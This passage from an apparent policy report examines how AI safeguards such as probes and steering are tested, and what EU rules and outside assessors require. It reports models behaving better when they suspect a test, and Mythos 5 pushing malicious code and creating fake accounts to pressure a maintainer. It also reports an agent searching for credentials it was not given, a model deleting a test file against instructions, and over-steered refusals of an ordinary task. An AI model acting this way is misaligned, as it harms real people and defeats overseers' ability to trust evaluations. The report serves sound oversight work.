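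If a model takes the disturbance from steering as a sign that it is being tested, it may behave better, and the audit will understate misbehaviour. Random control vectors don't fully solve this, because a model may notice some vectors much more often than others. This report does not claim that the problem has distorted any real audit.

### Newer models suspect more

Models distinguish tests from real use internally even when they don't mention it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe for this distinction on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, and it classified every prompt in an insider-trading test as a test. However, a probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no" answers, without any context, reached 0.682, so some of the signal may be unrelated to tests.

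Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely separated tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Suspicion of being tested has since grown. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

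Developers have published less about the effects of this suspicion. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still included steering against evaluation awareness. It also reported that steering against awareness of being graded changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The white-box section of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies instead on a tool that translates activations into English.

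Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, forum user cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

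A simple experiment gives some idea of how much knowing about a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum user peralice (2026) took a task that invites cheating and added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The finding is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. It also shows only how the model behaves when told about the test, which may differ from how it behaves when it merely suspects one.

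Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

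*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of tests, and counting good and bad runs does not distinguish between them.

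### Why a good score says little about a control

The same ambiguity affects any safeguard that a tester judges only by the system's outputs. In one coding task, Mythos Preview searched for credentials that nobody had given it. When Anthropic steered it away from a feature for "unsafe and risky code", it no longer considered searching for them and did the task by ordinary means. Steering it strongly towards the same feature also stopped the search, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. A test that counted only credential searches would score the two settings alike, although only the first completes the user's task.

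A probe's failures are even harder to detect from the model's output. If the probe misses a harmful request but the model refuses it anyway, the user gets the same refusal as if the probe had worked. The miss is visible only when the model complies with the request.

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a model that has a probe. The model refuses 990, and the probe catches 9 of the other 10, so 99.9% of the prompts end safely. If the probe stops working, 99.0% still do. Because the model refuses so many of the prompts itself, the system would meet a 99% release requirement with or without a working probe.

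A smaller test may show no difference. With 100 prompts, a system with a dead probe has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

The dead probe starts to matter when the model's refusals weaken. Suppose a new jailbreak cuts refusals from 990 to 900 out of 1,000 harmful requests. A probe that still catches 90% of the 100 harmful answers lets ten through, while a dead probe lets through all 100.

The system prompt in a real product can mask a model's weakness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, improved the results. A test on claude.ai alone would therefore understate the weakness, and customers who use the model without those instructions would not be protected by them.

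### Testing each safeguard alone

The remedy is to test each safeguard with the others switched off. In the example, all 1,000 prompts then depend on the probe. If it catches 90% of them, 900 end safely, and if it doesn't work, none do. The difference in the share of safe outcomes between a working probe and a broken one grows from 0.9 percentage points to 90.

Switching off a model's refusals is difficult because retraining it to comply also changes the activations that the probe reads. It is better to leave the deployed model unchanged and record the probe's score for every prompt, whether or not the model refuses. If the probe also reads answers, the tester can run previously recorded harmful answers through the deployed model.

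The probe's recall on all 1,000 prompts may differ from its recall on the few that the model answers, where the probe is needed, because those few may be unusually well disguised. If the probe catches 9 out of 10 of them, its true recall on such prompts could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, so the developer has to collect many more.

Fault injection tests the tests themselves. The developer deliberately breaks one part of the system and checks whether anything registers the damage. For internal controls, the faults could include several that Khatri's serving library is designed to avoid:

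| Injected fault | What an adequate test would show |
|---|---|
| Replace every probe score with zero | Known harmful prompts no longer raise alarms |
| Give the probe the wrong vector from the right layer | Scores differ from those recorded offline |
| Assign one user's activations to another | An alarm appears under the wrong session |
| Discard half the tokens | Short harmful passages go unflagged |
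| Set the steering strength to zero | The intended change in behaviour disappears |

If a test suite still passes after developers deliberately introduce a fault, its earlier passes were not evidence that the fault was absent. Developers should run such tests on a copy of the system, because breaking a live safeguard leaves users without it. In live service, they can send a known harmful prompt at regular intervals and check that it triggers the alarm.

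An auditor can similarly check steering that suppresses evaluation awareness by training a model to misbehave only when it doesn't suspect a test, then seeing whether the steering exposes the misbehaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models that act differently under evaluation. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a fault that researchers train into a model may be easier to expose than one that arises by accident. Fault injection also covers only the faults someone has thought of.

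### The case for judging by outcomes

People suffer harm from what a system does, not from its activations. If a system refuses harmful requests across a wide range of realistic conditions, the public has little reason to care which component produced the refusals. Developers add a second safeguard so that the system stays safe when the first one fails. On this view, the system with the dead probe passed its test because it was still safe enough.

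The July incident supports this view because the model's behaviour in a test with real internet access revealed it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators who follow this advice can act on the result without first establishing what the model believed.

Internal evidence can also be less certain than behaviour. Anthropic found that its probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview was noisy and agreed only weakly with a tool that describes activations in English. In another case, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how someone would grade the deletion, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grading. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suspected a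 limitation of the autoencoder. That may be correct, but nobody could check it independently, whereas anyone could confirm the deletion.

End-to-end tests also find problems that tests of single components miss. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the system can pass the conversation to an older model. Anthropic ran about 720 investigations per model with these safeguards on and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the older models are less aligned. Testing the classifier alone would have shown only that it blocked the request correctly, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have involved the older model.

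These are good reasons to require end-to-end tests, but they don't make such tests sufficient. The argument from redundancy fails if nobody knows how many safeguards are working, because a system with a failed safeguard no longer has the redundancy its developer is counting on. The argument from outcomes holds only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests, and evaluation awareness casts doubt on that. Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 card that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and called for realistic tests of the highest-stakes uses.

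### Which claims each test can settle

| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test of behaviour | How often the whole system fails under the tested conditions | Which safeguard prevented harm, and how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test |
| One safeguard with the others off | That safeguard's error rates on the tested inputs | Whether the rest of the system responds properly to its alarms |
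| Fault injection | Whether the tests and alerts detect a particular fault | Faults that nobody injected |
| Reading activations for signs of awareness | Whether a signal associated with suspicion is present | Whether the suspicion changed the behaviour |
| Steering against awareness, with controls | Whether changing the activations in that direction changes behaviour | Whether the vector represents awareness, and how often the unsteered model would misbehave in use |
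| The same system with a probe on and off | How much harm the probe prevents on the tested inputs | How much it would prevent against new attacks |

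## What AI laws, standards and outside assessors now require

Developers currently choose which of these tests to run. The European Union has binding rules on AI safety, but as of December 2026 they do not require any specific test for probes or steering. A regulator would have to rely on general duties, which largely let the developer choose the metric, test data and pass mark.

### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

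The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places detailed duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. A general chatbot is not among them, so the duties would apply to a misuse probe like Google's only if someone built the model into a high-risk product.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also resist attacks, including inputs designed to make the model produce errors.

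The article does not mention activations or other model internals. Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts job applications, and steers the underlying model to reduce bias against older applicants. The company would have to declare how accurate the tool is, but not how it performs without steering or whether the steering vector works for the reason given. If the tool also had a probe to catch manipulated applications, the duty to deal with adversarial inputs would apply to the probe. But the article would let the company report only the probe's AUROC, which doesn't show how many attacks the probe catches at its threshold.

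These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Regulators presume that a company that follows one of those documents, called harmonised standards, complies with the corresponding duty. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until one covers accuracy and robustness, companies have no agreed way to show that a level of either is "appropriate".

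### NIST and ISO/IEC guidance

Meanwhile, companies can use voluntary guidance. NIST's 2023 advice to pair every accuracy figure with a representative test set applies directly to probes. Its 2025 outline on testing, evaluation, verification and validation is non-binding input for a future standard.

ISO and its sister body IEC have published technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements. One from 2020 on testing AI, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, does deal with a network's internals. It describes neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. If a network has four units, and one test activates the first two while another activates the second and third, coverage is 75%. Because coverage measures only how much of the network the tests exercised, a probe could miss every attack even at 100% coverage.

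ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in functions that keep equipment safe. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. A linear probe more plausibly belongs in the second or third class than in the first because, although the probe itself is simple, its input comes from a network with billions of parameters.

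### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires companies that make the most capable general models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

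The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It directs companies to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety chapter sets out how to meet Article 55. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the law.

The examples in the Code's clause on safety measures include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, which is roughly what a misuse probe does, and changing a model's behaviour, which would cover steering. The clause does not mention probes or steering by name. Any measures a company uses must be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks.

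An appendix contains the closest thing to a test requirement. Companies must test their safeguards in as much depth as the decision to release the model depends on them, taking into account:

- how far the safeguards work as planned;
- how far anyone has evaded, disabled or subverted them;
- how likely their effectiveness is to change.

For a probe, a demanding regulator could read these provisions as calling for error rates at the deployed threshold, tests against an attacker who can see its alarms, and a retest after every model update. The appendix does not specify any of these tests, so a company could argue that less testing is enough.

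Under the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, evaluators should get access to activations "as appropriate" and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks. An outside team could use the activations to recompute a probe's scores. It could also use the less protected version to generate harmful answers, then replay them through the deployed model.

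A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases. The company must also know of no difference, including in the safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. Shire and Kim found that an update can halve a probe's recall. A company that hadn't retested its probe wouldn't know about such a drop, so it could still qualify for the exemption.

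### A safety case for one probe

Before releasing a model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe each safeguard and its limitations, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It resembles the safety case that UL 4600 requires for autonomous products. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions.

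Here is a short safety case for an imaginary probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe catches at least 90% of harmful requests and flags at most 1% of harmless ones |
| Conditions | Single messages in English of up to 10,000 tokens, sent to one model version with 8-bit weights and a fixed system prompt |
| Evidence | On data its developers never saw, the probe caught 285 of 300 harmful requests and flagged 12 of 2,000 harmless ones; scores in the live software matched those in the test |
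| Remaining doubt | Nobody attacked the probe with feedback from its alarms; one company wrote all the harmful requests; experts disagreed about some labels |

The argument connects the evidence to the claim. The probe missed 5% of the harmful requests, but at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 7.6%, so recall is at least about 92%. By the same reasoning, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.97%. Both figures support the claim, though the false-positive rate does so only narrowly.

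An assessor would then look for weak steps in the argument, such as test requests that are mostly rewordings of one another. The argument stops applying when the model is updated, because a new version falls outside its conditions and needs new evidence.

This safety case would be one branch of a safety case for the whole model. The company might claim that the model gives attackers little help, citing the model's refusals, account bans and the probe. That larger claim could be false even if everything in the table were true, for instance if attackers split their requests over several messages.

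### What outside assessors may inspect

Someone other than the developer has to examine such arguments, and in late 2026 two companies began letting outside assessors do this while working inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and the nonprofit lab Transluce as assessors. Both arrangements are voluntary, though the companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators.

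| Assessor | May inspect | May publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six staff | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Its own assessments; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
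| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety case documents | Findings on released models only |

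None of these assignments centres on the error rates of a deployed probe. Goodfire's methods are the closest match, but its goal is to monitor and debug training. METR's work is closer in purpose than the others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR recently stress-tested monitoring at OpenAI and has a preliminary agreement with the company for a second assessment of monitors. The second assessment would cover OpenAI's activation classifiers only if the company includes them. Apollo Research will study whether monitors would detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers, which concerns the model's thoughts more than a probe's threshold. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* include raw reasoning but do not mention activations. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what OpenAI approved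 or declined.

OpenAI's arrangement has drawn criticism for giving outsiders less than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

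Even an assessor with good access may be able to publish little of its evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

A report on a probe could have the same problem. The probe's layer, threshold and missed prompts would help attackers, so a company has good reason to keep them private. Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Anthropic can also require METR to redact information about model architectures, which might include details of where a probe reads. Readers might then learn that METR considers a probe adequate without seeing its recall.

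Researchers who favour embedded assessment want more than these pilots offer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months, and includes monitoring AI agents inside companies as one of its three priorities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model misses risks that arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment.

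### Whether to set a binding standard now

Voluntary testing depends on the developer's consent, which is the strongest reason to act now. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access, and either company could end its programme. Developers also count errors over different units, so customers and regulators can't compare their figures without a common rule.

A rule on testing probes could require a developer to state the probe's operating conditions, report its false-positive and false-negative rates at the deployed threshold on data the developer had not seen, and repeat the test after every change to the model's weights. Regulators could adopt such a rule without settling every scientific question first. The US military's test manual already takes a similar approach.

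Supporters of waiting can reply that the methods are still changing fast. A standard written a few years ago might well have used AUROC as its measure and allowed probes that fail at their thresholds. Researchers don't yet agree on which examples count as deception, so a mandatory test could certify a probe that detects something else. The Code acknowledges that finding the most effective safety methods remains an evolving challenge.

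The EU had to postpone the AI Act's deadlines because it set them before the methods for meeting them existed, but a delay doesn't produce those methods. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only postponed the deadlines.

A badly designed rule could also make models less safe. If developers had to do extra testing only when they added a probe, some would leave the probe out. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a company to show a probe's error rates only if it cites the probe as a reason its model is safe to release. Companies could still run untested probes as an extra, but they couldn't use them as evidence that the model is safe.

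This would work for misuse probes, because testers already know how to count these probes' errors. It would work less well for deception probes and for steering meant to make a model honest. For those, a regulator could require developers to disclose what they tested and which other explanations they ruled out, but could not yet prescribe a test that settles whether the control works.
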